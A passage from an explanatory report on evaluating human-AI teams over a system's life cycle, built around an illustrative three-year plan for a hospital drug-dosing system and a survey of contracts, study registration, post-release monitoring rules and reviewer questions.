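Stopping doesn't have to mean rejecting the system. If nurses miss too many errors in the repeated sessions, the designers can change the screen and the hospital can run that stage again. A system can also go back a stage after release, for example when an update gives it a new job.

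Some systems need fewer stages. If an agent drafts staff rotas, a manager can see a bad rota and correct it, so the employer could reasonably go from a demonstration to ordinary use with a monthly check. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops about making autonomous systems dependable, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn that requirements can be too strict as well as too weak. They also conclude that assurance is "not once and for all", because an argument that a system is safe holds only under its assumed conditions.

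### Three years in one hospital

Suppose a hospital with 12 wards signs a three-year contract for the drug-dosing system, starting in January 2027. All the figures in this plan are illustrative. A ward-hour is one hour of use by one ward, and each ward uses the system for 40 hours a week.

| Stage | Dates | Waves | Exposure | Staff time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | January 2027 | One session with 20 nurses | 40 nurse-hours, simulated | 120 hours | End of January: continue or reject |
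| Repeated sessions | March–April 2027 | Eight weekly sessions with the same nurses | 320 nurse-hours, simulated | 480 hours | End of April: start a field trial or redesign |
| Limited field trial | July 2027 – June 2028 | June, September and December 2027, March and June 2028 | 7,280 ward-hours | 1,575 hours | December 2027: safety check. July 2028: extend to all wards or stop |
| In-service monitoring | August 2028 – June 2029 | November, February and May | 23,040 ward-hours | 820 hours | June 2029: renew or retire |
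| Retirement, if chosen | July–December 2029, with follow-up during 2030 | Two before withdrawal, four after | Falls to zero by December 2029 | 1,400 hours | Before each ward switches off |

Six wards take part in the field trial. Two start using the system in July 2027, two start in October, and two work without it until the trial ends. The hospital chooses the order at random. This stage takes 600 hours of staff time for nurses' tests (120 nurses, one hour in each of five waves), 125 hours for pharmacists to check prescriptions, and 850 hours for a half-time evaluator.

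The hospital sets its limits in advance. It starts the field trial only if nurses catch at least 85 per cent of planted wrong doses in the last two simulated sessions. During the trial, a fall of five points relative to the comparison wards leads to retraining, and the hospital suspends the system if the fall reaches ten points. Six wards are too few to detect a small loss reliably, so passing the trial mainly rules out a large one.

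Even a perfect record in the trial would not settle whether the system is safe. If no serious dosing error occurs in a given number of hours, the highest rate consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly:

maximum rate = 3 / hours

After 7,280 hours without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 2,430 hours. The 12 wards together use the system for 24,960 hours a year, so the hospital could face as many as about ten serious errors annually. If the next 23,040 hours also pass without a serious error, that upper limit falls to about 2.5 a year. These estimates assume that the rate is constant and that somebody notices every error, which is why the pharmacists keep checking prescriptions after the trial.

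The decision about renewal comes six months before the contract ends because nurses may need that long to retrain. Much of the follow-up falls in 2030, after the supplier has received its last payment. Unless the hospital sets aside money for this follow-up at the start, it is unlikely to happen.

The whole plan takes about 4,400 hours of staff time. At £40 an hour, that is £176,000, or about 9 per cent of a £2 million contract.

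### Paying for the later waves

A contract could reserve that 9 per cent in a separate budget for the evaluation. It could also hold back part of the supplier's fee until the supplier delivers readable logs, advance notice of updates and a copy of each version. This payment should not depend on good results, because the supplier would then have a reason to discourage tests that might go badly.

Public buyers have already tried using contracts to secure information. Amsterdam wrote standard terms for buying algorithms, which later became a basis for model clauses that EU public bodies can use. Such clauses can give a buyer information and the right to an audit, but someone still has to fund the analysis of the data. The airport that tested cleaning robots in return for free use of them made a less balanced deal, since nobody told its staff about updates.

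Health insurers can make payment conditional on follow-up. In 2012, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, agreed to cover heart valve replacement through a catheter, then a new procedure, if hospitals enrolled patients in a national registry that followed them for at least a year. An insurer could pay for clinical AI on similar terms and, because clinicians would be working with the AI, require tests of the clinicians as well as data on the patients. A research budget can also pay for follow-up, as with the US Air Force's study of trust in Auto-GCAS.

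Shared cars, sites and software reduce the cost of each study. The Volvo and Tesla studies came from a partnership between IIHS and MIT, which runs a consortium that collects driving data for carmakers, suppliers and insurers. Topcu and colleagues proposed a broader effort in which research sponsors would fund a network of autonomy institutes. Long and colleagues planned a public collection of protocol templates and starter guidelines, and had workshop participants design logging systems. These were plans, so they don't show that researchers will use the tools.

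Each EU country should have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation by August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A sandbox is a supervised setting for developing and testing AI. It could provide comparison sites and legal advice for the early stages, but it is less suited to the later ones because companies use sandboxes mainly before releasing a system.

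Registering a study plan takes little effort and is especially useful when a study has several waves. Without a registered plan, a company could stop after the wave with the best result and call that the end of the study. Registration has the longest history in medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large US-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other practices changed too, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

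Some journals go further and accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44 per cent of such papers in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this route for riskier ideas, but a gap this large suggests that many null results otherwise stay unpublished. For human-autonomy teams, it would be valuable to report that nobody lost any skill over a year, or that a trial failed because participants refused to work without AI, as METR's did.

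### What the law requires after release

Monitoring duties could provide much of the data for the later stages, but most of them focus on the machine.

| Rules | What they cover about the machine | What they cover about the people |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Performance throughout the system's lifetime | No specific measure |
| UN rules on automated driving | Performance on the road and safety-related events | Interactions with users, including handovers |
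| UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance | Failures, deactivations and distance driven | Unavailable drivers and the speeds drivers set |
| US vehicle incident reports | Crashes involving automation | Little about behaviour before the crash |
| US medical-device rules | Malfunctions, deaths and serious injuries | User errors that contributed to harm |
| US defence testing | Performance in realistic conditions | Typical users, mainly before full fielding |

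The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance for as long as they are in use. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, also requires an analysis of how a system interacts with other AI systems, where relevant, but doesn't explicitly require the same for interaction with people. Suppliers must also check continuing compliance with the Act's other requirements, which include human oversight, so a strict regulator could ask for evidence that oversight still works after a year, although the text doesn't specify what that evidence should be.

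The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to monitor their operation according to the supplier's instructions and pass on relevant information (as reprinted by SpringLex, 2024). If the instructions for the dosing system don't mention unaided tests, a hospital could probably comply without running one.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, probably including the dosing system. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Including a section on error detection and unaided performance in that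 template would be a simple way to extend monitoring to the team.

A UN forum adopted the first global rules on fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers will need audited safety management for the whole life cycle, continuous monitoring and a data recorder in each vehicle. The rules rely more on this evidence than on pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting records in *ADS* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

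The rules have two versions, for countries with different approval systems, and reports differ on when they take effect. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that countries following the version known as a Global Technical Regulation still have to go through their own legal process and can decide not to adopt it.

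The draft covered the safety of interactions between the user and the system. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says that a car that may need a person to take over must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. This requirement concerns the team only at the moment of handover. In-service monitoring would be needed to find out whether drivers take longer to get ready after a year of uneventful trips.

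UN Regulation 171 covers cars that only assist the driver, such as those with lane centring. Its original text requires a report to the approval authority at least once a year. If the system has changed significantly, the report must separate results from before and after the change, which many research studies fail to do. Most of the required figures concern the car. The two about drivers are the number of times the system reacted because the driver was unavailable, and the share of distance driven with a speed limit set above the one the system had determined.

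The report doesn't have to include early attention warnings. This is a serious gap, because in the Tesla study early warnings became more frequent while later ones became rarer. A manufacturer could add the number of early warnings per 1,000 miles, grouped by how long the driver has had the car, at little cost.

Monitoring also has little value if nobody uses it when deciding what to allow next. In January 2026, a UN working group discussed more amendments to Regulation 171, covering more manoeuvres that the car starts itself and longer periods with hands off the wheel. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated safety before the earlier amendments, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The working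 group sent the draft on for a vote in June. A staged programme would require evidence from the existing uses before allowing new ones.

In the United States, NHTSA already collects incident reports on automated and Level 2 vehicles. In 2026 it asked to continue for three more years, with simpler reports focused on safety-critical information. These should help it find dangerous defects, but crash reports alone can't show how attentive drivers who didn't crash were, or how many miles they drove safely.

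US rules on medical devices come closer to covering the team, because hospitals and manufacturers must report when a device contributes to a death or serious injury, including through user error. For some higher-risk devices, the FDA can also order the manufacturer to run a follow-up study, normally for up to three years. The agency could use this power to make a manufacturer pay for a study of deskilling. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in ordinary use, including how clinicians interact with them, but the request does not require anyone to take these measurements.

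US law requires operational testing to show whether equipment works for typical military users in realistic combat conditions, so it should measure people and machine together. In December 2024, the Pentagon's test office issued a manual on applying this to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In practice, however, testing has tended to concentrate on the equipment, according to *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025).

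Later monitoring was weaker still in 2022, when the National Academies found that the Department of Defense had no system for periodically checking whether its AI still suited the conditions in which people were using it. They recommended that the Air Force create a workforce to maintain AI, as it has for aircraft. They also called for a record of unexpected behaviour that users could add to, and for user feedback after software updates. These recommendations would help monitor the team, though none involves testing people's skills.

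### When delay costs lives

If a system saves lives, people may die while an evaluator waits for the next wave. Some of the pilots Auto-GCAS has saved could well have died if testing had taken another year. The hospital's plan has the same drawback, since all 12 wards could have started using the dosing system in February 2027, straight after the demonstration, instead of waiting until August 2028.

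| Ward-months of use by December 2029 | All wards start in February 2027 | Staged plan |
|---|---|---|
| If the system helps and the hospital keeps it | 420 | 250 |
| If it does harm and the hospital stops after the field trial | 420 | 46 |

The staged plan gives up 170 ward-months of benefit if the system is good, and avoids 374 ward-months of harm if it is bad. Suppose the possible harm per month is as large as the possible benefit. The plan is then worthwhile only if the chance that the system does more harm than good, *p*, satisfies:

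374 × p > 170 × (1 − p)

This gives a threshold of about 31 per cent. If the harm is three times as large as the benefit, the threshold falls to 13 per cent. Both figures make the staged plan look better than it is, because they rest on the assumptions that the field trial always detects harm and that a hospital using the system everywhere never detects it.

The objection is therefore correct when a system is very likely to help. The hospital should then introduce it as fast as it can train people, choosing the order of the wards at random and measuring them as it goes. But the objection is only a reason not to make people wait for a long study. It doesn't justify ending the evaluation once the system is in use, since later measurements delay nobody.

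### Logs and simulations as substitutes

Companies already record what their systems do, and for some questions these logs make a separate study unnecessary. Logs can show how often people use a system, how quickly they work and whether they accept its suggestions, for thousands of users at little cost. Automated cars will record even more. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary by a British transport research company, lists time-stamped entries for who was in control, requests to take over, collisions and severe faults.

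These records could show that a driver took eight seconds to respond, but not whether the driver was asleep, reading or unsure what response the car required. Logs also can't replace unaided tests, or the pharmacist's checks and planted errors that show whether a nurse was right to accept a dose. A few hours of these tests and checks each quarter can make the logs far more useful.

Simulation also costs less, and it can compare arrangements that would be dangerous to try. Singh and Szajnfarber simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the road ahead. Either an AI or a person judged whether each road was clear and chose the route. The AI was faster, but its performance varied more with the terrain. Changing who decided and who could overrule whom significantly changed the results, even though the AI's technical performance stayed the same. The performance of mixed teams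 did not always fall between that of the person alone and the AI alone. Even enlarging the map changed how well some arrangements did relative to others.

This is good evidence that testing the machine alone is not enough. But the simulated people followed rules the researchers chose. In one arrangement, the simulated person became a little more trusting after each correct decision by the AI, and demanded 20 per cent more confidence after each encounter with a mine. The simulation therefore can't show how real operators' trust changes over months. It is best used before the demonstration, to choose two or three arrangements to test with people.

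### Users as test subjects

Putting an unfinished system into service makes the people around it test subjects, often without their agreement. The airport's janitors had to rescue robots running early versions of the software, and passengers had no say. A staged programme doesn't remove this problem, because its field trial still exposes patients to a system that may harm them.

Avoiding a field trial would not protect those patients if the hospital then used the system anyway. They would face the same uncertainty, with more wards affected and fewer people checking. The objection does justify stricter conditions for the trial. Nurses should practise on simulated prescriptions first, and a pharmacist should check every real dose in each ward's first month. The hospital should tell patients about the trial and submit it to an ethics committee. Someone who doesn't depend on the project's success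 should have the power to stop the trial.

The supplier should also bear some of the cost. Nurses who spend 20 minutes a shift reporting faults in an early version are doing development work, and the contract should require the supplier to pay the hospital for it.

### Questions for a reviewer

Suppose a supplier advertises "three years and 30,000 hours of human-autonomy team evaluation". The hospital's plan would produce roughly those totals, but so would 30,000 people who each used a system for an hour. If nobody measured the same people or teams repeatedly, or if all the measurements concern the machine, the claim is false however long the system ran. A reviewer can find out by asking:

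1. Who took part in more than one wave, and how far apart were the waves?
2. What did the evaluators measure about the people, apart from how much they used the system?
3. What would have happened without the system, and where does that estimate come from?
4. How well did people work with the system switched off, and was this while they still used it routinely or after a break?
5. How many of the hours included conditions in which the system could fail, and how many teams did they cover?
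6. How did the evaluators find errors that users had missed?
7. Which software version does each result describe, and is anyone still using it?
8. How many people or teams left, and did anyone contact them afterwards?
9. Did some teams get worse while the average stayed the same or improved?
10. Who repaired, restarted or worked around the system, and does the reported staff time include them?
11. Where is the original plan, and which of its planned results are missing from the report?
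12. Which result would have stopped the programme, and who had the authority to stop it?
13. Which stages of the life cycle has nobody evaluated yet?
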